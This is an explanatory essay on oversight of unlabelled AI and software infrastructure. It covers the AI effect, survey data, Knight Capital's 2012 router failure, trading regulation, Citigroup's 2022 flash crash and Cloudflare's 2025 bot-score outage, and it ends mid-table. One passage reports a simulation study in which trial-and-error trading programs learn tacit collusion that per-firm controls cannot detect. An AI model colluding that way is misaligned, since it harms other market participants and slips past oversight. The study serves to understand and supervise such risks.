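# Oversight of AI systems that have become ordinary infrastructure

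## How working AI stops being called AI, and why infrastructure goes unnoticed

Machine learning often ends up in products that few people describe as artificial intelligence (AI), such as the smartphone keyboard. When someone types "see you", the keyboard suggests "tomorrow", "soon" or "there". The simplest program for this job counts how often one word follows others in a large body of text. If "see you" appears 1,000 times and "tomorrow" comes next in 200 of them, the program gives "tomorrow" a probability of 0.2 and ranks it against the other candidates. Many newer keyboards instead use a neural network, which can take in more of the sentence. Chatbots, which people do call AI, also write by predicting what comes next, but with far larger networks and a good deal of further training.

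Whether a system is called AI affects its oversight, because officials, auditors and companies that check AI systems have to decide which systems count. They can leave out a program that nobody thinks of as AI, even though no one has judged it safe.

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour developers fit to data instead of writing it out as rules. During training, the program makes a prediction about an example, and a second procedure measures the error and adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce it. After many repetitions, the numbers reflect regularities in the examples, such as "tomorrow" following "see you". Developers never write these regularities into the code, so an inspector cannot find them by reading it and has to try the model on test cases.

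Optimisation software searches for the best plan or route under stated constraints. A van with ten stops can visit them in 3,628,800 different orders, and the software looks for a short route that also fits the delivery times and the driver's hours. It doesn't need machine learning to do this, though its travel times may come from a machine-learning model. Infrastructure is a system that other activities rely on and that its users normally take for granted, such as water pipes. Both machine-learning models and conventional software can become part of infrastructure.

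### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a technique AI once it works and is common. In *Machines Who Think*, the AI historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's practical successes, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, observed that successful ideas from AI tend to grow into separate disciplines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked in 2006 that people often drop the AI label once a technology is widely used. A popular quip known as Tesler's theorem defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet".

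Working AI stops being called AI for different reasons. Sometimes people change their minds about whether a task requires intelligence. Chess seemed to require it until IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and critics then attributed the win to brute-force search. Deep Blue did rely mainly on search, with little machine learning. In other cases, a technique moves from AI research into ordinary engineering. Getting a machine to read printed text was once a core problem of AI research, but it became a standard component as it grew reliable. Some researchers also avoided the term "AI" during AI winters, periods of disappointment with the field, because it had a bad reputation.

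Some philosophers defend the practice of no longer calling working systems AI. They argue that if a machine can win at chess by searching through enough moves, then perhaps chess never required the kind of intelligence people had in mind, and dropping the label corrects a mistake. They may well be right about chess, but their argument matters little for oversight, because a model makes the same errors whether or not it counts as intelligent.

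McCorduck, Minsky and Bostrom were reporting what they had seen, and their remarks include no measurements. The tendency can also reverse. Companies now put "AI" on products that they would have sold as software in the 1990s, so the label depends on fashion as well as technique.

### What people recognise as AI

Surveys give some idea of how much everyday AI the public recognises, but the most striking figure is also the hardest to interpret. Gallup (2025), working with Telescope, surveyed 3,975 US adults in late 2024. Only 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, while 99% reported using at least one of six common products that Gallup classed as AI-enabled. Gallup concluded that almost two-thirds of Americans use AI without knowing it. *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps* (Jones, 2025) gave the share as 64%, which is 100% minus the 36% who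 said they had used an AI-enabled product.

That subtraction combines people who don't know that an app contains a trained model with people who know that it learns from its users but still regard it as ordinary software. The second group is showing the AI effect. Gallup's headline describes both groups as unaware, but only the first lacks information about the product.

A quiz by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, came closer to testing whether people recognise AI. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports how 11,004 US adults answered six multiple-choice questions in December 2022, within three weeks of ChatGPT's release. Each question asked which of four options uses AI, and respondents could also answer "not sure". The question on fitness trackers was the easiest, with 68% correct, and the one on sorting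 spam e-mail was the hardest, with 51%. All six questions were answered correctly by 30% of respondents. Since a blind guess is right one time in four, probably fewer than half knew that spam filters use AI.

Recognition also varied with education. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% answered everything correctly, compared with 14% of those with a high school education or less. A regulator that waits for users to complain about AI may therefore hear from an unrepresentative group.

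Experts and the public disagree about how much AI there is in daily life. *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 79% of the AI experts surveyed thought people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or more, while 27% of US adults thought they did so themselves. Neither group was counting actual encounters, and people who work on AI may apply the word more widely. Kennedy's survey fits this explanation, since 44% of respondents with high quiz scores reported contact with AI several times a day, compared with 12% of those with low scores.

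Pew's newest figures, from February 2026, appear in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In its survey of 5,119 US adults, 36% believed they interacted with AI at least several times a day, up from 27% in December 2022. Growing chatbot use could alone account for the rise, since about half of adults now use chatbots, against a third in 2024, so the rise shouldn't be read as growing recognition of AI in the background. When asked which type of AI came to mind first, 29% named chatbots. Robots and science fiction followed with 8%, search engines got 3%, and the published categories include none for maps or spam filters. A first association is a poor test of knowledge, and 16% of the answers went into an unspecified "other" group. Still, chatbots have plainly become the standard example of AI, and they look nothing like the AI that plans a delivery route or filters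 an inbox.

The wording of a survey question makes a large difference. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reports a UK survey from early 2024 that gave respondents a list of tools and described them as AI. Of the 1,155 people who had heard of AI, 72% said they had used predictive text in the past month, 53% had used online recommendation algorithms, and 35% had used a generative chatbot. The country and period differ from Gallup's, so the figures are not directly comparable. But people evidently remember using these products when a questioner calls them AI.

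### Infrastructure and breakdown

A system can also go unnoticed for reasons unrelated to the word "AI". People stop thinking about many things that work, including water mains and power lines. *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) describes this through eight properties of infrastructure, and later researchers most often start from that account.

Infrastructure, in their description, sits inside other structures and technologies. It is "transparent", meaning that people can use it without reassembling it for each task. (In AI policy, the same word usually refers to disclosure, which is nearly the opposite.) It reaches beyond a single event or place. People learn to take it for granted as they join a community, while outsiders have to study it. It both shapes and reflects working habits. For example, generations of typists learned the QWERTY layout, and computer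 keyboards inherited its limitations. It connects to other systems through standards. It is built on what already exists, as when optical fibres run along old railway lines. It also "becomes visible upon breakdown", when the server is down, a bridge washes out or the power fails.

That last phrase is the famous one, and later writers usually credit it to Star's 1999 article "The Ethnography of Infrastructure", although the wording had already appeared in 1996. The article called on researchers to study boring things such as plugs, standards and official forms.

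The 1996 paper drew on fieldwork about the Worm Community System, a shared digital library built for some 1,400 biologists who studied a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. It was conventional software with no machine learning. Star and Ruhleder interviewed and observed more than 100 of these biologists at 25 laboratories over three years in the early 1990s. Most said they liked the system, but most had not signed on, and many turned to the young World Wide Web instead. This is good evidence of how hard it is for a new tool to become a background part of people's work. It is much weaker evidence that people notice infrastructure when it breaks down. Star and Ruhleder illustrated that claim with familiar examples, and their interviews followed the adoption of a new tool, not the attention users paid to an established one before and after it failed. How many people notice a given failure, and what they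 learn from it, therefore has to be established case by case.

Infrastructure can also be studied before it fails. Geoffrey Bowker, who studies the history of information systems, introduced the term "infrastructural inversion" in 1994 for deliberately studying the background system instead of the activity it supports. Star and Ruhleder's example is a history of American business in which the file folder is a central factor in how managers gained control of their firms. Bowker and Star later borrowed another example from the sociologist Howard Becker. The working hours of ticket takers and parking attendants, union agreements and the rental of the hall are all based on concerts lasting about three hours, so a composer who writes an eight-hour piece runs into costs unrelated to the music.

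Someone who applied this method to home delivery would ignore the parcel at first and ask which program chose the route, where its travel times came from, who may change it, and who would find out if it went wrong. An audit, meaning an examination against stated criteria by someone other than the team that runs the system, is one way to raise these questions on an ordinary working day. An inventory is another, if the people who compile it have a reason to include systems that work.

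### Visible to whom

Anthropologists have objected that much infrastructure is highly visible. The usual reference is Brian Larkin's 2013 article *The Politics and Poetics of Infrastructure*. According to *The Anthropological Study of Infrastructure*, a 2016 essay, Larkin pointed to infrastructure as spectacle, since states build big projects partly to display their own modernity. The Mexican government also wanted people to notice the rural roads it built under Solidaridad, a programme of the early 1990s. The essay describes television commercials for the programme, with a theme song by a large group of celebrities.

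Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala observe in *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems* that public-sector strategies tend to present AI as a source of efficiency and positive social change. A government can promote AI in general while few people know about the particular programs its offices use, so publicity about AI is a poor guide to how much anyone knows about a given system.

Another objection is that infrastructure is not in the background for the people who maintain it, such as an engineer on night call, or for the people it serves badly. The geographers Stephen Graham and Nigel Thrift argued in 2007 that breakdown is the normal state of infrastructure, which survives only because users and repair crews keep mending it. *Internet-human infrastructures* (2020), a study of StreetNet, a community computer network in Havana, argues that the human work behind the internet can stay hidden and show only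 "at the seams", where something breaks, or "at the edges", in poorly connected regions. At the edges, people with bad connections notice the infrastructure every day, even when nothing has broken.

Star saw infrastructure as a relation between a system and the people who deal with it. She and Ruhleder gave the example of household water, which a cook relies on to make dinner, a plumber sees as something to fix, and a city planner treats as a variable in a calculation. *Infrastructures as indicators* (2007), a blog post on her 1999 article, quotes a shorter version of the point: "for a railroad engineer, the rails are not infrastructure but topic". The internet does not support a blind person's communication without a Braille terminal, so a network that one person forgets about is a barrier to another. Star and Ruhleder therefore asked *when* something is an infrastructure, rather than what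 is one.

This accounts well for the repair crew and the people at the edges, but less well for Larkin's point, because a monumental dam can impress the people who get their electricity from it. This leaves a narrower claim, that ordinary users seldom think about how a system works while it serves them well. It also suggests that overseers might ask maintainers and badly served users about faults, since they may know about them months before anyone else.

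People who build AI also rely on infrastructure they may not notice. Berman (2023), in *Machine Learning practices and infrastructures*, studied computational notebooks, the programs in which many machine-learning developers write and run code. Following Star's advice to look at breakdowns, Berman analysed 21,555 questions from programming forums, many of them posted because a tool had failed or the developer could not get it to work. Developers used notebooks to learn their trade and to connect code, data and computing power from many suppliers. Berman concluded that this convenience risks hiding matters such as the origin of training data from developers. The forum questions are more direct evidence of dependence on notebooks than of neglect of data, which Berman infers partly from earlier research. If the inference holds, asking a system's developers will not always reveal what is in it.

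### What repair does to attention

Research on algorithmic systems in public bodies gives a further reason to doubt that failure brings lasting scrutiny. In one of five studies introduced by Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala, Kevin Carillon worked inside a public broadcaster and observed what happened when its recommender system, the software that suggests programmes to viewers, went wrong. Each failure gave staff a chance to investigate a system they did not fully understand, but they got it running again without addressing the root cause, a practice Carillon calls patching. On this account, the system stays opaque after each failure as much because of staff habits as because of its mathematics.

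Other systems never fail clearly enough to be noticed. Marja Alastalo and Iiris Lehto spent time with a team in Finnish primary health care that used a software robot to check data. Such robots usually repeat fixed clerical steps and need no machine learning. This one never fully worked or fully broke down, and it needed constant help from the staff. A manager who looked only at the finished data might have thought the work was automated.

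Skilled maintenance has a similar effect. When maintainers prevent every problem, Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala note, it looks as if nothing interesting has happened. They also point out that a system can break down without changing at all, because the world around it has changed. This is a common hazard in machine learning. A keyboard model trained some years ago still runs exactly as before, but its training data lacks the names and slang that have appeared since. As the model slowly goes out of date, each user gets slightly worse suggestions, which may never prompt anyone to investigate. An outage is easier to notice because it interrupts a great many people at once, as one at the internet company Cloudflare did in November 2025.

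### Unlabelled, unnoticed and uninspected

The term "invisible AI" is used for three conditions that call for different remedies. A system is unlabelled if people do not call it AI, unnoticed if its users do not think about it, and uninspected if no outsider checks it. Labelling a phone keyboard as AI would fix the first condition and might make a few users think about it, but the keyboard would still be uninspected. A program can also count as AI in law but not in conversation, or the other way round.

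A system that isn't called AI can still get plenty of attention, as credit scores do. Many scores rest on fairly simple statistics, and borrowers rarely call them AI. But borrowers do think about them, especially after being refused credit, and bank supervisors examine how lenders build and use scoring models.

Some hospital scanners contain software that uses a neural network to turn raw measurements into a clearer picture. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews the maker's evidence before the software goes on sale, and it publishes a list of devices that it describes as AI-enabled. Patients simply don't notice the software, because they have other things to think about during a scan.

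Chatbots are the best example of systems that everyone calls AI and that people know they are using, but that get only thin inspection. Outsiders do test the leading models, but they seldom control the means of testing. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out that the computing power, model access, test data and funding lie largely with the developers under evaluation or with institutions in a few rich countries. In a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that the Kenyan team ran any of the models itself.

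## Share trading: the Knight Capital failure and rules that ignore the AI label

Unlike chatbots, the software stockbrokers use to handle share orders is something few people would call AI, and much of it contains no machine learning. Regulators in the United States and Europe have still written detailed rules for it. Most of these rules are function-based, meaning that they apply because of what a system does, whatever technique it uses. A label-based rule applies only if a system meets a legal definition of AI.

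Order routers are a common type of trading software. A customer who wants to sell 10,000 shares sends one order to a broker, but no single exchange may have enough buyers at a good price. The router can divide this "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and send them to several exchanges. It has to count the shares sold so far, or it would go on selling after the customer's order was complete. On 1 August 2012, part of the router at the US broker Knight Capital failed to keep this count.

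### Knight Capital's router

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The fault came from a feature called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the router's servers. Power Peg relied on a function that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that function earlier in the router's code. The move disabled the count for Power Peg, and Knight didn't retest Power Peg afterward.

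Seven years later, the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, but reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July 2012 Knight installed the code in stages on its router servers, and a technician missed one of the eight. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check. The missed server still held Power Peg, and the flag on the new orders would start it.

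When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders in rapid sequence, however many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. Over about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of child orders for 212 customer orders. They led to more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, covering over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. That is almost 19,000 trades for each customer order, or about 1,500 a second. (In its press release, the SEC (2013) gave 4 million as the number of orders, but the settlement order uses that figure for executions.)

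When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could stop orders. The monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and lagged in heavy trading. Technicians searched for the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one repair attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers still held Power Peg, so it started running there as well.

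When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks it didn't want. In 74 others it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned. It eventually lost over $460 million on these positions and needed $400 million in new cash to stay solvent, according to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Makes Cybersecurity Mandatory for Securities Exchanges* (2014). In 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

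Knight had received a warning that morning. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that named the router and the error, "Power Peg disabled". A separate set of orders, meant for trading before the open, had triggered the emails because of the same faulty installation. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before 9:30 or used them afterwards to find the fault. Even someone who read one might not have been alarmed, since Power Peg was supposed to be disabled.

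Knight's router was conventional software, and the SEC's account mentions no machine learning. An engineer could have found the fault by reading the code on the eighth server, but reading code seldom reveals a fault in a trained model. The case matters for AI oversight because a broker could put a trained model in the router's place, and the model would need the same controls. The router had no AI label because it was not AI, and Knight's staff had stopped noticing Power Peg, but a rule already required Knight to review the controls around the router.

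### The market access rule

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and firms had to comply with most of it from July 2011. It covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or on an alternative trading system, a trading venue that is not a registered exchange. Before an order reaches the market, the firm's controls must block it if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it looks like a duplicate. With narrow exceptions, the firm must control these checks itself, even when a customer generates the orders. It must document the controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

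When the SEC (2010) explained the rule, it was especially worried about "naked" access, in which a broker lets customers trade under its identity without any checks on their orders. It also gave the example of a malfunctioning program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm took two minutes to detect the malfunction, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Knight's failure came 21 months later and lasted 45 minutes.

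The rule applied to Knight because Knight was a broker with direct access to the market, so nobody had to decide whether its router was AI, or even whether it was sophisticated. A rule limited to systems labelled as AI would probably not have covered the failure. The SEC had written its rule with both computer malfunction and human error in mind, and Knight's failure involved both.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Among other failings, the SEC found that Knight had no control that compared orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no guidance for technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Double-checking the installation could have prevented the failure.

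The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year by then, and Knight had carried out reviews under it. In 2011 its compliance department concluded that the firm's controls satisfied the rule. The department had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. The list of systems and controls left out one trading desk until July 2012, although that desk had been involved in several trading errors in the preceding months. The chief executive's certificate for 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting mistake that he did not notice.

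Knight could also have learned from a smaller failure. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend disaster drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight patched that system, much as the broadcaster's staff did in Carillon's study, and added an item to a checklist. It did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

One failure is little evidence of how well the market access rule works overall, because the mistakes its controls stop rarely lead to a public enforcement order. The case shows how a firm can carry out the required reviews without examining the system that is about to fail. Reviewers who work from an inventory of existing controls are especially likely to overlook a missing one, because the inventory has no entry for it.

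### Regulation SCI

After Knight's failure and a series of technical problems at exchanges, the SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI) in November 2014. For over two decades, the SEC had overseen the securities markets' technology mainly through a voluntary programme, as it explained in *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014). The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, had recommended in 2004 that the SEC make the programme's standards mandatory, citing participants that had not adequately acted on SEC inspectors' advice.

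Like the market access rule, *Regulation SCI* (eCFR, 2014) applies whatever technique a system uses. It covers "all computer, network, electronic, technical, automated, or similar systems" that directly support trading, order routing and several related tasks. Organisations under the regulation must test their systems, and any changes to them, before putting them into use. When responsible staff have good reason to think that a system has failed, broken the rules or suffered an intrusion, the organisation must notify the SEC immediately and follow up in writing within 24 hours. It must generally tell affected members too. If an event has little or no impact, the organisation need only record it and, if it was a disruption or intrusion, include it in a quarterly summary report.

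The SEC also receives a quarterly report on material changes, including planned ones. A material change is one large enough to require new testing or approval, and each organisation sets its own reasonable criteria for what counts. Once a year, objective and experienced reviewers must assess the organisation's risks and internal controls, including how it develops software. Such a review might have caught Knight's missing installation check.

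But Regulation SCI would not have applied to Knight's router. When the SEC adopted it, it covered about 44 organisations, mostly exchanges, clearing agencies and large alternative trading systems. Gibson Dunn (2014) noted that it did not extend to market participants such as broker-dealers. An article on Mondaq explains that a broker running a large enough alternative trading system does come under the regulation for that system.

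The SEC proposed in 2023 to extend Regulation SCI to a broader range of important market participants, according to freewritings.law (2025). It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* lists 14 proposals withdrawn at the same time, including one on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use AI. In July 2026 the eCFR's list of covered organisations still did not include brokers as such. Function-based rules have boundaries too, and this one depends on the type of firm, so two firms could run identical routers and only one would have to report a failure.

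### The flash crash of May 2022

On 2 May 2022, European share prices fell sharply for a few minutes in what became known as the Nordic flash crash. Stockholm's main index dropped by nearly 8% in five minutes, Banking Dive reported. The crash began with a typing mistake at Citigroup's broker in London. Again, the regulators' accounts describe conventional trading software and do not mention machine learning.

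A trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered that figure in the field for the number of units. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the order software displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. Some warnings were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and these stopped $248 billion of the basket. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of them.

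The remaining $196 billion went to Citigroup's trading system, which rejected seven more orders. That left $189 billion for an algorithm that divides large orders into small pieces and sells them over the day. This limited the damage, as did other controls that suspended many of the orders while the algorithm ran. It still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after placing it. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA wrote only that the sales "coincided with" the fall in the indices, though some press reports blame the trade outright.

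The trader cancelled the order before the staff monitoring for such events made contact. One monitoring team was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts. A second team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 notices of suspended orders, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). That team emailed the covering desk about 20 minutes after the cancellation and followed up four hours later.

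The main missing control was a hard limit on the total value of a basket, which Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used since 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms, also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. Such tests can miss a fault that appears only when one system passes an order to the next. The two regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total. 11KBW (2024) described the Prudential Regulation Authority's case as the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

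### What EU law counts as algorithmic trading

The crash also led to a review across the European Union. In 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, and national regulators examined the checks that firms apply before sending orders. Most firms had them, but practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA used the findings in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published in February 2026. ESMA (2026) noted in its announcement that the briefing is non-binding, so it explains how supervisors read the law and creates no new duties.

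The law is MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment firms and trading venues. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which "a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders", with limited or no human intervention. The parameters include whether to place an order, when, at what price and for how many shares. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's guide to the briefing, lists the exclusions, which cover systems that only route orders to trading venues, process orders without setting any parameters, confirm orders, or handle trades after completion.

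The definition therefore excludes a simple router, which chooses only the venue, but includes a smart router that also sets something else, such as the size or timing of an order. In the briefing, ESMA also says that trading is still algorithmic if an algorithm sets the size of an order and a trader then clicks to approve it.

The definition excludes a neural network that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, provided no algorithm executes the trader's order, but includes a short script that divides orders into equal parts. That makes sense if the main danger is software acting on the market faster than people can intervene, but less sense if the trader follows the network's advice every time.

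Knight's router would almost certainly have counted as algorithmic trading under this test if Knight had been trading in the EU with today's rules in force. The SEC described the router's "core function" as dividing parent orders into child orders, which it did according to how many shares were available to trade. The router therefore determined the quantity of each child order, and probably the timing. ESMA lists the automated slicing of orders before execution as an example of algorithmic trading. The exclusion for routers covers only systems that do nothing except route orders, and Knight's also divided them.

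The answer would be different if the router had passed each customer order whole to a single exchange. It would then have been a simple router, outside the EU definition, although a fault could still have made it send the same order thousands of times. ESMA expects firms without algorithmic trading to have controls against mistaken orders under general duties to manage risk, but the detailed requirements for algorithmic traders don't bind them. The American test is simpler here because it depends on market access, not on what the router decides.

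ESMA expects firms that do fall under the definition to have almost exactly the safeguard that Knight lacked. When an algorithm sends child orders, the firm should check their combined volume or value against the parent order, to prevent "possible loops of the executing algorithm". Power Peg had a check of this kind until Knight accidentally disabled it. The check is therefore safer outside the code it monitors, where a change to the router can't remove it unnoticed.

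### Hidden algorithms and gradual changes

Firms may also fail to recognise that they are using an algorithm. ESMA warns that without a shared understanding of the word "algorithm", firms may under-report their systems and leave them without the required tests and controls. This resembles the problem with the AI label, because a firm that thinks of its software as "just a router" may never ask whether the rules apply. Function-based rules apply whether or not anyone calls a system AI, but someone still has to recognise what the system does.

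Under-reporting is a greater risk with bought software, which may contain algorithms that the buyer knows little about. ESMA holds the investment firm fully responsible for the tools it uses, whoever built them. The firm should have access to test documents and records, and it should be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. A supplier may not want to disclose how its product works, so the contract has to include this access from the start. If one company generates an order and another executes it, the company that executes it must make sure the order meets the technical rules.

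Firms must retest an algorithm after every material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. ESMA says firms should consider retesting after changes such as new slicing logic, a different data supplier or the retraining of a machine-learning component. Retraining can change how a model trades without any edit to the code, so a firm that checked only for code edits would miss the change.

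Small adjustments can also add up. Suppose a firm recalibrates a model every week, and the model's typical order grows by 1% each time. No single change looks material, but after a year the orders are about 68% larger. ESMA wants firms to manage this risk, though the briefing's general definition doesn't settle when the total change becomes material. A firm could compare each new version with the last one it fully tested, as well as with last week's.

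Trading software that contains machine learning may also come under the EU's AI Act, which defines an AI system partly by whether it infers how to produce its outputs. The Act adds little for now, because trading is not on its list of high-risk uses, although the list is reviewed annually. ESMA mentions only transparency duties for systems that interact directly with people. A neural network that trades shares therefore gets most of its specific obligations from trading law, which does not mention AI.

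ESMA has nevertheless drawn some conclusions about AI from that law. Firms must assess their algorithms every year, and ESMA says supervisors should check whether the assessment takes AI into account. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, so ESMA concludes that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. That standard is demanding for a large neural network, because a firm can describe what data goes in and how the model behaves in tests but may struggle to explain a particular trade.

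### Orders that pass every check

Limits on price, size and repetition work best when a fault makes a firm's trading look abnormal, as Knight's did. They are much weaker against harmful strategies whose individual orders look normal. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji used a simulated market to study one such possibility in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025).

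Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several speculators know what an asset is worth, while other participants trade for unrelated reasons. If the speculators buy heavily, they push the price towards the true value and reduce their own profits. As a group they would earn more by holding back, but each can gain by trading more than the others. The researchers gave the speculators' decisions to programs that learn by trial and error. Each program tries different trades, records the profit and gradually favours the choices that have earned the most. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

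The programs still learned to trade less aggressively, and earned more than they would have under competition. When there was little random trading, aggressive trades were visible in price moves, and the programs learned to respond to such moves by trading aggressively themselves. This threat kept all of them restrained. When random trading was heavy, they became restrained because of a flaw in how they learned. A large trade would sometimes lose money through bad luck, and a program would then stop trying large trades and never discover that they were profitable on average. Because the programs all learned in the same way, they all became too cautious. In both cases, prices reflected the asset's true value less accurately.

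The simulation shows that collusion can arise without any agreement, but not that this happens on real exchanges. Real traders use various methods, change them often and face competitors that the model leaves out. If such collusion did happen, pre-trade controls would have nothing to block, because the programs profit by trading less. Competition law would also be hard to apply, since it usually depends on finding an agreement between the parties.

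ESMA asks firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set their limits, and it names reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods these programs use. But each firm sets limits only for its own orders, and this kind of collusion becomes visible only when someone compares several firms' behaviour. Exchanges and market supervisors are better placed to do that, though they would still have to distinguish learned collusion from ordinary caution.

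## Web traffic filtering: the Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Unlike Knight's router, Cloudflare's network uses a machine-learning model to help tell human visitors to websites from automated ones. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file meant for that model stopped most of the core traffic on the network for about three hours.

Cloudflare operates between websites and their visitors, and blocks attacks and unwanted automated traffic. Its content delivery network keeps copies of a site's pages in data centres around the world and sends each visitor the nearest copy. About 20% of the world's websites use the network, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Gundelach et al. (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, looked up the internet addresses of a million popular sites and found that 37.6% belonged to Cloudflare, compared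 with 14.5% among the top 1,000. They think smaller sites favour Cloudflare for its free and cheap plans, which have bot detection switched on by default. The owner of a small site may therefore be filtering traffic without having chosen to.

Visitors seldom notice any of this, because a site's address looks the same whether or not Cloudflare handles the traffic.

### The bot score

A bot is a program that sends requests to websites automatically. Search engines use bots to index pages, and criminals use them to try stolen passwords. Cloudflare gives business customers who buy its full service a score from 1 to 99 for every request. According to Cloudflare's *Bot management*, a score of 1 means Cloudflare is certain the request came from a bot, and a score below 30 usually indicates one.

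Some of these scores come from fixed rules. One detection engine compares each request with a database of known malicious patterns and gives a match a score of 1, or 29 if Cloudflare is still assessing the pattern. Most detections come from the machine-learning model, which gives scores from 2 to 99. According to Cloudflare's *Bot detection engines*, the current model uses details of the request, the session and the browser to estimate the probability that the visitor is human, then converts that probability into a score.

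The score affects a visitor only through the rules that the customer sets. A shop might block every request that scores below 30, while a newspaper might ask those visitors to pass a test.

### From a permission change to a crash

A configuration file lists the details that the model uses, which are called features. Cloudflare generated a new copy of this file every five minutes and sent it to all the machines on its network, so that the filter could keep up with new kinds of bot. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, a post-mortem published that day, the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), traced the failure to the way Cloudflare produced the file.

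The list of features came from a cluster of database servers. Users sent their queries to a database called "default", which fetched the data from underlying tables in another database, "r0". When a user asked which columns a table had, the answer covered only "default". At 11:05 UTC, as part of an effort to make the system more secure and reliable, Cloudflare changed users' permissions so that the answer also covered the columns in "r0".

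But the query used to generate the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database. It now returned the same columns from both databases, which added duplicates to the file.

The file then went to Cloudflare's proxy, the program that receives each request, runs the security checks and passes the request on. To save time, the proxy reserved memory for the features in advance, with a limit of 200. The model used about 60, which seemed to leave plenty of room, but the faulty file contained more than 200. (Prince also describes the file as having doubled in size. Twice 60 is only 120, and the post-mortem doesn't explain the difference.)

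The proxy's code checked the limit and correctly produced an error. The next instruction was written as if no error could occur, so the program crashed and visitors got an error page. Unlike Knight's $2 million limit, which wasn't connected to anything, Cloudflare's limit worked, but nobody had written what the proxy should do on reaching it.

### A score of zero

Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of the proxy at the time, and only the new version crashed. The old one kept carrying traffic but gave every request a bot score of zero. In Cloudflare's documentation, *Bot score*, zero means "Not computed", but a rule that blocks every score below 30 also blocks zero, so customers with such rules turned away real visitors. Customers on the old version who didn't use the score in their rules noticed nothing.

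A rule covering only scores from 1 to 29 would have let in these visitors and any bots. The customers' rules were reasonable as long as every request had a real score, much as the database query was reasonable as long as it returned one set of columns.

The old proxy's failure was also harder to detect because it produced no server errors. An engineer watching only the error rate would have thought the proxy was healthy.

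### Why engineers suspected an attack

The main events, in UTC, were these:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the database permissions |
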